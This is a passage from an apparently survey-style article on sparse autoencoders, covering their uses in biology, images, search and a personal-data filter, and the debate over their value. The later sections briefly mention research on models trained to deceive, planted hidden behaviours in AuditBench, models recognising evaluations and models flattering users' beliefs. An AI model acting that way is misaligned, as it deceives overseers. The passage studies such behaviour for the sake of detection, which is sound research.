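| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The improvement in prediction is small. Tsui and colleagues report that latents did better than both baselines in 67% of these comparisons. That figure seems to include ties, since latents came first in 13 of the 24 comparisons they list and tied for first in three. Across all their tests, including harder ones, the figure was 58%.

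The advantage with few labels contrasts with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes on text had no average benefit when labels were scarce. The results may differ because Tsui and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each protein, on sequences closely related to the ones they wanted to predict, while a general dictionary has to cover far more material with its latents.

In the hardest test, which was also the closest to an engineer's real problem, the probes trained only on variants that worked worse than the natural protein and had to rank variants that worked better. Neither latents nor raw activations did well. Tsui and colleagues conclude that an SAE can't make up for a lack of useful information in the protein model.

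Latents can also correlate with laboratory measurements without any training on those measurements. According to *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, a mutation can weaken a latent for a known feature, such as a binding site, at several positions in the protein. The more positions where the latent weakened, the more function the protein had lost in experiments. This gives the latents biological meaning beyond a database label, but a comparison with raw activations is still needed to show whether latents predict the loss better.

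### Designing new proteins

Steering works in protein models too, at least in simple cases. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found latents that respond to this pattern. When they amplified one of these latents at a single glycine, ESM-2 also gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later, at an unedited position. Latents for glycine in general affected only the edited position. The experiment shows that the latents influence ESM-2's predictions, but it doesn't show that steering can produce a useful protein.

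Tsui and colleagues tried to design better proteins. They amplified the latents with the largest weights in a probe trained on 24 variants, then used ESM-2 to turn the result into a new sequence. As a baseline, they searched for sequences that scored highly on the other probes. SAE steering produced the best design on five of the six datasets and tied for best on the sixth.

For five datasets, though, a neural network estimated how well the designs would work. The sixth dataset has laboratory measurements for combinations of mutations at four positions in a bacterial protein, so the researchers could look up the real values:

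| Method | Average of the designs | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 3.61 |
| Search using the output-score probe | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| Search using the raw-activation probe | 0.08 | 1.69 |

Random mutations did better than both searches. With only 24 training examples, the probes were probably inaccurate, and searching for the highest score can favor sequences that a probe mistakenly scores too high. The best SAE design was only slightly better than the best random one. The SAE designs' average was twice as high, but that may be partly because ESM-2, which tends to produce plausible proteins, helped generate the sequences. Steering ESM-2 along the raw-activation probe's direction would be a fairer comparison.

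*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* also reports that steering with latents increased an enzyme's computer-predicted activity, rather than activity measured in a laboratory.

### Naming concepts in images

Images are easier to check because people can look at them. Peng and colleagues note that early SAEs worked directly on images and learned simple parts such as edges. Newer SAEs work on the activations of image models. One of their main uses, besides removing styles and objects from image generators, is building classifiers that people can understand.

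In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They could name each latent after the word whose vector was closest to the latent's direction, because CLIP represents words and images in the same space. Suppose a latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the word "stripes" has (0.5, 0.87) and "wheel" has (1, 0). The cosine similarities are about 1.0 and 0.6, so the latent gets the name "stripes". A linear classifier can then use the named latents as inputs, and its weights might show that "stripes" counts towards "zebra".

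The concept bottleneck probe in the SHIFT experiment needed a list of concepts at the start, whereas this method finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. It gives each latent the closest word as its name, even if no word fits, so a user should look at the images that activate a latent before trusting its name.

Another difficulty, as with language models, is that the concepts can change from one training run to the next. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes to a set of images can lead to a very different dictionary. Older methods of dictionary learning were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The study's solution is to require every latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

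dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ, where the weights wᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1

Here dᵢ is a latent's direction and each aⱼ is the activation for a real sample. If three samples have activations (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), an equal mixture of the first two gives the direction (2, 1). No mixture of the samples can produce the direction (−3, 5). An ordinary SAE could learn either direction. Restricting directions to mixtures of real samples makes the dictionary more stable, which matters if a scientist wants to publish a claim about a particular concept. But a stable latent can still be wrong, for instance if it reflects a bias present in every version of the data.

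*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with the full activations of medical-image models. Ten latents recovered up to 87.8% of the full activations' performance. Ten readable latents could help a doctor check a prediction, but the full activations still performed better.

The percentage is also hard to judge without a lower baseline. If the measure were AUROC and the full activations scored 0.9, random guessing would recover 0.5/0.9, or 56%. The most informative comparison would be with ten principal components, which are just as compact but usually harder to interpret.

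### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

At least one study has used an SAE to reach a finding that held up on new data, although the evidence for it is still limited. Blood contains fragments of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including these fragments, and used it with blood from 81 people to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire investigated how the classifier worked.

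Researchers trained an SAE on Pleiades and estimated how much each latent contributed to a classifier's diagnosis of Alzheimer's. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical change to DNA, rather than to fragment length.

They then tested the idea without using Pleiades or the SAE. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the original group. A logistic regression on those 11 measures was tested on 25 people from a different group, alongside classifiers built from other kinds of information:

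| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The combined classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

On its website, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. A test on 25 people is weak support for such a large claim. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one of those patients from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08. The confidence intervals for fragment length and methylation also overlap substantially, so the test does not establish that fragment length is the better signal.

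It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed. Goodfire had also trained ordinary probes, which showed that Pleiades represented both fragment length and methylation. The SAE added evidence about which of the two the classifier relied on. Goodfire might have gotten that evidence more simply by changing the fragments' length or methylation and checking how the diagnosis changed. Cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection, so someone might also have tried it for Alzheimer's without looking inside a model.

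Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. It has begun validating the result in larger groups, but finding a biological cause would also require laboratory experiments.

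## Use in products, search systems and public tools

Anthropic has used SAEs in audits of several successive Claude models, which is the clearest case of continuing use outside research papers. The best-documented use in a customer-facing service is a filter for personal data at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Search companies have tested SAEs and released models built on them, but these releases don't show that any live search service depends on such a model.

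### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), co-written with Rakuten staff, describes a filter built to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to Rakuten's AI agents before further processing. The filter had to handle English and Japanese, run on every message and miss very little. To avoid training on customers' private data, the developers trained it on synthetic messages, then tested it on real ones.

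Each message passes through Llama-3.1-8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the user. An SAE with 32,768 latents encodes each token's layer 12 activation. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then uses the latent strengths to classify the token as one of four kinds of personal data or as none of them.

On real messages, the SAE probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Most earlier studies found the opposite. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including the large shift from synthetic to real text, the SAE's relatively small dictionary, and the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. In a test on synthetic data, SAE probes did better on Japanese but not on English, which fits the explanation about Japanese text. However, the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and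 a different SAE.

Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task. This simpler method matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of the tokens was enough. Neither measure is ideal for a privacy filter, because the first counts an address as missed if the filter removes one extra word, and the second counts it as found even if half of it gets through.

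Goodfire argues that a company can cheaply add new probes to the same model without affecting the existing ones. That is a good reason to prefer probes to repeated fine-tuning, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations.

Goodfire estimates that its SAE probe cost a tenth as much to run as prompting GPT-5 Mini to find personal data, and a five-hundredth as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B gave an F1 score of 51%, against 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. Peng and colleagues cite this work as a sign that SAEs can compete on known concepts when cost matters. But the savings come from reading a small model's activations, and Goodfire acknowledges that raw-activation probes save just as much.

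Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its sales page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, puts the lower end of the saving at 15-fold instead of 10-fold. Both accounts state that Rakuten deployed the filter, but neither gives figures on its performance since then.

Rakuten's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published six months before Goodfire's post, describes guardrails that remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of AI models. It does not mention SAEs or Goodfire, and Rakuten answers "N/A" to a question about its research and investment in areas that include interpretability. The co-authorship is therefore the best evidence that Rakuten endorses Goodfire's account.

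### Searching with latents instead of words

A traditional search engine keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Searching the index is fast, but a search for "car" misses a document that uses only "automobile". Dense retrieval avoids this problem by turning each text into a vector and looking for similar vectors, but these are harder to search efficiently and to interpret. SPLADE, an established compromise, uses a language model to give each text a short list of weighted vocabulary terms, including related words that the text does not contain.

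An SAE can supply latents in place of those terms. Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a system, called SPLARE, at Naver Labs Europe. They took a 131,000-latent dictionary from Llama Scope, left it unchanged and fine-tuned the language model beneath it. For each latent j, the weight in a text is

u_j = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(w_ij))

where w_ij is the latent's value at token i and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The relevance score multiplies the query's weight by the document's weight for each latent and adds the results. If a query has weights of 2 for "India" and 1 for "casualties", and a document has 1.5 and 2, the score is 3 + 2 = 5.

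The researchers also trained SPLADE on the same language model and data, so this is one of the fairer tests of an SAE in any application. The table gives nDCG@10 scores out of 100, which measure how high the relevant documents rank in the first ten results. If a query has one relevant document, ranking it first scores 100 and ranking it third scores 50.

| Type of search | SPLARE, English training | SPLADE, English training | SPLARE, multilingual training | SPLADE, multilingual training |
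|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9 | 52.9 | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| Multilingual | 56.3 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| Medical | 62.9 | 61.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Legal | 51.2 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| Chemistry | 70.0 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| Code | 55.1 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

With English-only training, latents scored about two points higher than vocabulary terms on multilingual, medical and legal search, but multilingual training removed most of that advantage. On code search, latents did worse than terms with either kind of training, apparently because the most active latents were too general. The best dense model in the comparison, Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, scored 70.9 on multilingual search, well above SPLARE's 62.3. SPLARE has a practical advantage in speed. It searches 8.8 million passages in about 5 milliseconds per query, not counting the time to run the language model on the query. Keeping only 100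 latents per document lowered SPLARE's score by 2%, while keeping only 100 terms lowered SPLADE's by more than 6%.

Some of the efficiency credited to SAEs comes from limiting how many latents each token can activate, and vocabulary-based systems can limit terms in the same way. In *From Tokens to Concepts*, Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026) built a smaller SAE-based system that matched the accuracy of SPLADE, which is vocabulary-based. A query and a document shared an average of 0.67 active latents, compared with 1.47 active terms for SPLADE, so there were fewer matches to process. But when the researchers limited SPLADE to eight active terms per token, the same limit they had used for latents, its average also fell to 0.67, with about the same accuracy.

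By November 2026, a vocabulary-based system had overtaken a leading SAE-based one. *SPARSEUP* (Formal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared a new vocabulary-based model with SlideOn, a public SAE-based retriever from LightOn. The new model did better on 11 of 13 benchmarks, although it led by only half a point on the standard BEIR collection (59.2 against 58.7). The team included the lead researcher on SPLARE and one of SlideOn's developers, so unfamiliarity with SAEs is unlikely to explain the result. Like Zong's version of SPLADE, the new model limits how many terms each token can activate.

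### Adding an SAE to an existing search model

SPLARE requires training a retriever. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found that an SAE can also produce a usable index from a dense retriever that is already trained. Working partly at the search company Mixedbread AI, they trained an SAE on the retriever's token activations and treated the latents as words in BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 gives a rare word more weight than a common one:

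weight = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and n is the number containing the word. In a collection of a million documents, a latent active in 1,000 of them gets a weight of about 6.9, and one active in 400,000 gets about 0.4.

The benefit depended on the original retriever. On BEIR, the method raised the older Contriever model's score from 0.415 to 0.474, but the stronger Nomic model's score only from 0.521 to 0.526. The researchers tuned BM25 for each dataset, so the second gain is too small to mean much. For a model that compares separate vectors for every token, the score fell from 0.547 to 0.500.

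The gain was much larger on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weakness of representing a whole text as one vector. The share of relevant documents in Contriever's top ten rose from 2% to 41%. But BM25, a standard keyword search method, found 94%, so keyword search is the better first choice for this kind of problem.

Multilingual embeddings encode the language of a text as well as its meaning, so a Chinese query tends to return Chinese documents even when better answers exist in other languages. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) correct this by training an SAE on the embeddings and finding latents active in at least 99.9% of texts in a language. They set these latents to zero and decode the rest into an ordinary embedding, which an existing database can store.

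On two collections of parallel texts, nDCG@20 rose from 0.536 to 0.653 and from 0.714 to 0.861. Passing the embeddings through the SAE without removing anything raised the scores by less than 0.01, so the improvement came from the removal. On the first collection, the score for Chinese queries doubled from 0.34 to 0.69, while the score for Russian queries barely changed.

Editing a stored embedding took 0.0445 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 milliseconds to encode the text again. For 100 million documents, that is about 1.2 hours of GPU computation instead of 23. However, the method requires knowing each text's language, and a user with that information could simply subtract the language's average embedding. Kim and colleagues did not include this baseline in their main comparison. It is worth testing because a similar difference of averages easily beat SAE latents at controlling the language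 of a chatbot's replies. About 3,450 latents are active for an embedding of only 1,024 numbers, so the code is not especially sparse.

### Public dictionaries and commercial interfaces

SPLARE relies on public releases. Its dictionary comes from Llama Scope, and the labels for its explanations come from Neuronpedia, the website that catalogues latents. Google's Gemma Scope allowed the researchers to compare dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents without training any themselves, and they found that search quality rose steadily each time the number of latents doubled. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope provide similar dictionaries for newer models, but these are sets of weights, so a user still has to run the language model and build the application.

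Labels written for the original Llama may not fit the latents in SPLARE. Formal and colleagues froze the dictionary to preserve its meaning, but they fine-tuned the model that supplies its input. In one example, SPLARE ranked the correct English document 4th for a Tamil query about how many Indians died under British rule, while SPLADE ranked it 23rd. Many of the latents behind SPLARE's match had sensible labels, such as India, colonial powers and military casualties, but others were labelled as local accommodation and corporate structure.

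Companies have also offered steering directly to users. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge chatbot was a demonstration. In September 2024, Goodfire previewed a chat interface that let people steer Llama-3-8B with SAE latents. In December, it launched a commercial platform, announced in *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024). The launch shows that Goodfire expected demand, but it isn't evidence that customers kept using the product to steer models. In the Rakuten project, Goodfire used Ember to develop a detector rather than to steer a model.

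Even in the Rakuten filter, SAEs may not always have been the best choice. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, describe the filter as in production, but also list detecting personal data among the tasks on which SAE latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

### What a dictionary costs

A linear probe is so small that its cost is easy to overlook. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the comparison with an SAE the size of Goodfire's is:

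| | Linear probe | SAE with 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 4,096 | 268 million |
| Storage at two bytes per weight | 8 kB | 537 MB |
| Multiplications per token | 4,096 | 134 million |

The last row covers only the encoder, since a detector does not need the decoder. Running the first 12 layers of Llama takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per token, and the encoder adds about 5% to that. The share is larger for a small model such as DistilBERT, which Zong and colleagues used. Its layers have about 43 million weights, while the encoder of their 65,536-latent SAE has 50 million.

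Training compute varies even more. Clavié and colleagues needed less than two hours on one A100 GPU, and Zong and colleagues needed about 35. On average, each Gemma Scope SAE took roughly 0.05% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which is a lot for one SAE.

Labelling can cost more than training. The cheapest version of HypotheSAEs, described earlier, cost $0.15 for 20 latents, or at most 0.75 cents each. At that rate, labelling all 65,536 latents in Zong's dictionary would cost about $490. If an A100 costs $2 an hour, training it would cost $70.

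A shared dictionary can repay this only if it makes each new question cheaper to answer. The number of questions needed is

N = F / (p − s)

where F is the cost of the dictionary, p is the cost of building a linear probe for one question, and s is the cost of finding and checking a latent instead. Suppose a probe needs 200 labelled examples and a latent needs 50 to check it. The first row below instead uses AxBench's machine-written examples, which cost less than a cent per concept, and assumes that the latent needs no checking at all.

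| Source of the examples | Probe (p) | Latent (s) | Questions to recover $560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | $0.01 | $0 | 56,000 |
| People, at 10 cents per example | $20 | $5 | 38 |
| Experts, at $1 per example | $200 | $50 | 4 |

These prices are only illustrative, but they show that the answer depends mainly on the cost of labelled data. With machine-written examples, the user would need nearly as many questions as the dictionary has latents. Labelling only the latents that come up would reduce the initial cost to little more than $70, and the number of questions in the middle row to about five.

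The calculation also assumes that the latent works as well as the probe. In AxBench, the latent with the matching label was a much worse detector than the probe, so a user might have to check several latents before finding a good one. At Rakuten, the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe were trained on the same synthetic examples, so the SAE saved no labels and p and s were about equal. No number of questions would have recovered the cost, so the SAE was worth using only if it found more of the personal data.

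When a labelled dictionary is public, someone else has already paid to train and label it (F). If it has a suitable latent, it can save the user money on the first question, though the user still pays to run the encoder on every text.

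## Which test should decide whether SAEs are worth the work

Researchers who disagree about SAEs mostly accept the same experimental results but differ on which tasks matter and which other methods an SAE has to beat. The dispute intensified in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction.

### What DeepMind stopped and what it kept

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In the March announcement, Smith and colleagues wrote that they would do less "fundamental" SAE research, meaning attempts to better understand and improve SAEs. They planned to compare versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

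The team kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring failures that nobody understands, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the technique's main faults. Its later work fits this description. In late 2025, McDougall and Conmy, who both signed the announcement, released Gemma Scope 2 with colleagues, and Smith and Nanda co-wrote the study that used SAE embeddings to compare collections of text.

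Smith and colleagues called the failure to detect harmful requests in unfamiliar forms disheartening, but not enough by itself to justify a change. Their reasons for the decision also included three other negative studies, on probing, steering and unlearning, and faults in the dictionaries such as absorption and poor sensitivity. A latent with poor sensitivity often stays inactive on texts that fit its label.

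Of the three other studies, only AxBench came entirely from outside the team. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing study, and Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study, so a small group of people chose many of the tasks. This overlap doesn't suggest a bias against SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the probing researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results kept disappearing when they found a stronger baseline.

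### The argument from missing successes

The case that Smith and colleagues make can be set out in five steps:

1. If SAEs were a large advance, researchers could easily find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.
2. Researchers have looked for such tasks and found few.
3. So SAEs in their current form are probably not a large advance.
4. The hope of a large advance was the main justification for the field's heavy investment in SAEs.
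5. So the field has probably invested too much.

Smith and colleagues present the last step as speculation. They also found it surprisingly hard to decide how much any one result should change their minds. A success may be cherry-picked, a failure may come from an unsuitable task, and even several successes may not justify the effort spent on the research.

The argument is stronger if the failures are independent. Suppose a large advance would beat the baselines on half of all reasonable tasks, and a minor tool on one in ten. Four independent failures are then about ten times as likely for the minor tool (0.9⁴ = 0.66) as for the large advance (0.5⁴ = 0.06). If all four have the same cause, they count as one failure, and the ratio is only 1.8 (0.9/0.5). Most of the replies to DeepMind propose a shared cause.

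Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who led the SHIFT study, objected to the choice of task. Marks argued that a probe on a few SAE latents might not transfer better than an ordinary linear probe, even if the SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use.

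Marks was responding to Nanda, who had written that people originally had very ambitious hopes for SAEs. They hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent them crisply and break activations down completely. Nanda still found the first hope promising and saw the probing experiment as a test of the other two. Nanda replied to Marks that it also mattered how far the SAE probe fell short of the linear probe. Nanda would have been happy with a small gap, but a large one suggested that the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

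One reader of the announcement suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the labellers'. A linear probe would then match the labels better even if the SAE described the model better. The reader proposed predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. This would remove the labellers' judgement from the test, but a linear probe would still be a strong baseline, since it can be trained on records of refusals too.

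### Does it matter whether the user knows the concept?

Peng and colleagues propose instead that these tasks all failed because they start from a concept the user already knows. They call a concept unknown if the user cannot name it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it affects clicks.

Their best argument for the distinction is that missed examples do much less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only 60 of the 100 headlines that express it. A detector based on the latent misses the other 40. Someone looking for hypotheses only needs the latent to suggest the idea of surprise, because a language model can then check all the headlines for it directly. However, a latent that misses too many examples may never make the shortlist.

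They base the positive half of their case on two studies. One is HypotheSAEs, which several of them helped create. The other is Anthropic's work on tracing the steps behind a model's answers. In one experiment, a model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". Interventions supported the idea that the model plans its rhymes ahead. Someone who had not thought of this possibility would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

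Several cases in earlier sections do not fit the distinction neatly:

| Task | Concept known at the start? | Result for the SAE | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing styles from an image generator | Yes | Best on its benchmark | No difference-in-means baseline |
| Finding personal data at Rakuten | Yes | Higher recall than raw-activation probes | A small fine-tuned model did as well or better |
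| Removing gender from a profession classifier | Yes | Nearly as good as training on balanced data | Deleting gendered words also works |
| Finding hidden behaviours in AuditBench | No | Little benefit | The auditing agent was a small model |
| Finding faults in labelled datasets | No | Found the faults | Linear probes also found those on which they were tried |

Peng and colleagues acknowledge exceptions like the first two and do not rule out SAEs for known concepts. Each of the three favourable results in the known group is missing a baseline or has a strong rival method, so they are weak evidence against the distinction.

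The bottom two rows are more of a problem because they show that simpler methods can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded this about finding faults in datasets, and Marks adds that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, was a good baseline in Anthropic's auditing game.

Peng and colleagues have a good explanation for why SAEs should do better at discovering unknown concepts, but researchers have not yet tested this use as rigorously as they have tested SAEs on known concepts. The known-concept tests cover 113 classification tasks and hundreds of steering concepts, with baselines that other researchers helped to strengthen. The evidence on unknown concepts comes from far fewer datasets and, in most cases, from the people who built the method. The known-concept results also looked better before anyone tried strong baselines.

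### Concepts with a name but no data

In a comment on the DeepMind announcement, Marks estimated that perhaps only 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He placed most of the value in overseeing how a model thinks when developers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, they may suspect that a model is just telling people what they already believe.

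In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, Marks distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the hard version, the developer has no examples on which the good and bad behaviours would differ. In the relaxed version, the developer has such examples but no labels for them. SHIFT is an attempt at a solution. It targets gender, which Peng and colleagues would count as a known concept, but the usual supervised baselines are unavailable because they need the missing examples or labels.

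In a reply collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah, a co-author of the DeepMind announcement, doubted that this problem would arise in practice if developers made a serious effort to create the data. It is fair to assume that effort, because interpretability takes serious effort too. How hard the data is to create probably depends on the problem. Biographies of female professors are easy to write, but it may be hard to write questions that a very capable model can answer correctly and its human judges get wrong.

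Marks has also become less sure that SHIFT itself works on harder problems. After another researcher matched its results by deleting gendered words, Marks worried that SHIFT might succeed only because it does roughly the same thing. If so, it would fail wherever word deletion fails, which is where developers would need it.

He also pointed out that a strong simple baseline can weaken the case for all interpretability methods, not only SAEs. For example, a developer who can find a model's fault by searching its training data has less need for any of them. But reading the tokens that a linear probe scores highest is itself an interpretability method, so if that reveals a fault in a dataset, it weakens only the case for SAEs.

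### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

In December 2025, Nanda's team based a general policy, which it called pragmatic interpretability, on the lesson it had drawn from SAEs. Researchers start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping a model from recognising tests. They then choose a proxy task, which is an objective task that can be studied on current models and should track the larger goal. The policy allows curiosity-driven work, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether that work has produced anything an objective task can confirm.

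Nanda said he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve reconstruction and interpretability scores, and that the team learned more from proxy tasks. He said SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew the concept. Nanda therefore largely agrees with Peng and colleagues on the facts.

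Nanda's main example of useful interpretability was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. He said that ambitious attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless there, and that subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another had worked instead. His account leaves out that Anthropic also used an SAE to find that concepts related to fakery had become more prominent during training. The example supports using simple methods for steering, but it also includes a use of SAEs for discovery.

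Other researchers defend the ambitious goal. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso calls giving up on SAEs an overcorrection. He argues that nobody can fully understand how language models think without finding the concepts they use, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. He admits that SAEs did not help with his own research, which used networks small enough to analyse by hand. He also blames some of the bad results on automatic labelling, which should improve as language models get better at writing specific descriptions.

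He proposes several repairs. An SAE could use earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or researchers could train that choice with reinforcement learning. Concepts might also have a different structure from the separate directions SAEs assume, such as points between a set of extreme examples. These ideas justify more research but don't show that SAEs already work. A two-week check would probably reject most of them before anyone knew whether they worked, which is a drawback of the pragmatic policy. But without a practical test, researchers can go on improving a score that means little.

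Tom McGrath of Goodfire questioned whether the debate should be about SAEs. He prefers the term "interpreter models", which is broader and doesn't assume one design, and argues that people can learn something new about a model only through unsupervised learning. His argument supports the goal of SAEs, but a different unsupervised method might reach it with fewer resources. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for SAEs that need fewer resources, or for clustering methods with similar benefits.

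### What a practical success can prove

In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks good evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. Like the pragmatists, they think researchers should judge an insight by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress*, Marks proposes testing whether an insight solves a problem that nobody can solve any other way. Such a solution is evidence that the insight is real, even if the problem is a toy. In the sequel, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he advises using standard machine learning for problems that show up readily in a model's behaviour.

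Marks's standard would exclude many of the tasks in earlier sections, including spam detection and keeping regular expressions out of code. It is a sensible way to test whether interpretability offers anything unique, but a company may still want a method that does an ordinary job more cheaply.

Success on a task also does not prove that an explanation of the model is correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a small case can illustrate. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. The second is normally 0, and the output depends on it. A researcher takes the activation for an input without the concept, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the direction (1, 1) with the component from an input with the concept, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1).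 The edit changes the output, but it does so through the second entry, a route that the model was not using.

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four things people often mean when they say SAEs work. An SAE may recover the true structure of some data, produce latents with accurate descriptions, reveal computations the model actually performs, or help with a task. None of these guarantees the others. DeepMind's argument is mainly about whether SAEs help with tasks, while Garriga-Alonso cares most about whether they reveal the model's actual computations.

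Their survey of 138 studies, from October 2026, also attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in the studies' goals, baselines, labels, selection of latents and methods of intervention. For example, removing language latents helped multilingual search, but steering with SAE latents was much worse than using a simple direction for controlling the language of a chatbot's replies. Language was a known concept in both cases, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts cannot explain the difference.

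Some methods also use information that others lack. Lamsiyah and colleagues' LatDefuse system corrects answers that irrelevant documents have made wrong. It uses the correct answer to compute the edit, so its success rate is not comparable with that of a system that must detect and correct the mistake by itself.

The researchers say this reconciliation has limits, because two studies can use different baselines without that difference causing their disagreement. They propose testing every dictionary with the same rules for selecting latents and the same methods for deciding when to intervene, and comparing the results with those of simpler methods given the same labels and tuning budget. Such an experiment could show, for instance, how much of conditional unlearning's success comes from the gate.

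### A fair test of discovery

Since both sides now expect SAEs to be most useful for finding unknown concepts, the most informative experiment would compare them with strong alternative methods on that task. One way is to plant faults without telling the investigators what they are, then score their answers.

Researchers can easily plant concepts in artificial activations and check whether an SAE recovers them, but this tests only the SAE's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the true concepts in such data, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial experiment, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 concepts with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50. Results this sensitive to the settings cannot show how often a person using an SAE would find a real problem.

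AuditBench comes closer, because it plants behaviours in real language models and scores an agent's guesses. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with ten odd texts among 990 ordinary ones does something similar for datasets. A more decisive test could build on both:

1. People who have not seen the dictionary choose the faults. Otherwise they may pick concepts for which it happens to have a good latent. Some faults should be easy to find by reading examples, and others should appear only in rare situations.
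2. Some models and datasets have no planted fault, so that false alarms count against a method.
3. The main rival is one of the strongest available language models. It can read the data, write code, run searches and question the model under investigation. A second copy has the same tools and an SAE.
4. A third copy receives a shortlist in the same format, but from clusters, neurons or an SAE with a frozen random encoder. This shows whether the learned latents helped or whether any organised list of leads would have done so.
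5. Every copy has the same time and money. The researchers report the results both with and without the cost of training and labelling the dictionary, since some users can download one.
6. Each copy submits a short list of findings, and judges who don't know which tools it used compare the list with the planted faults.

The test also needs many different faults. If a method finds a share p₁ of the faults and its rival finds p₂, the number of faults each needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is roughly

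n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

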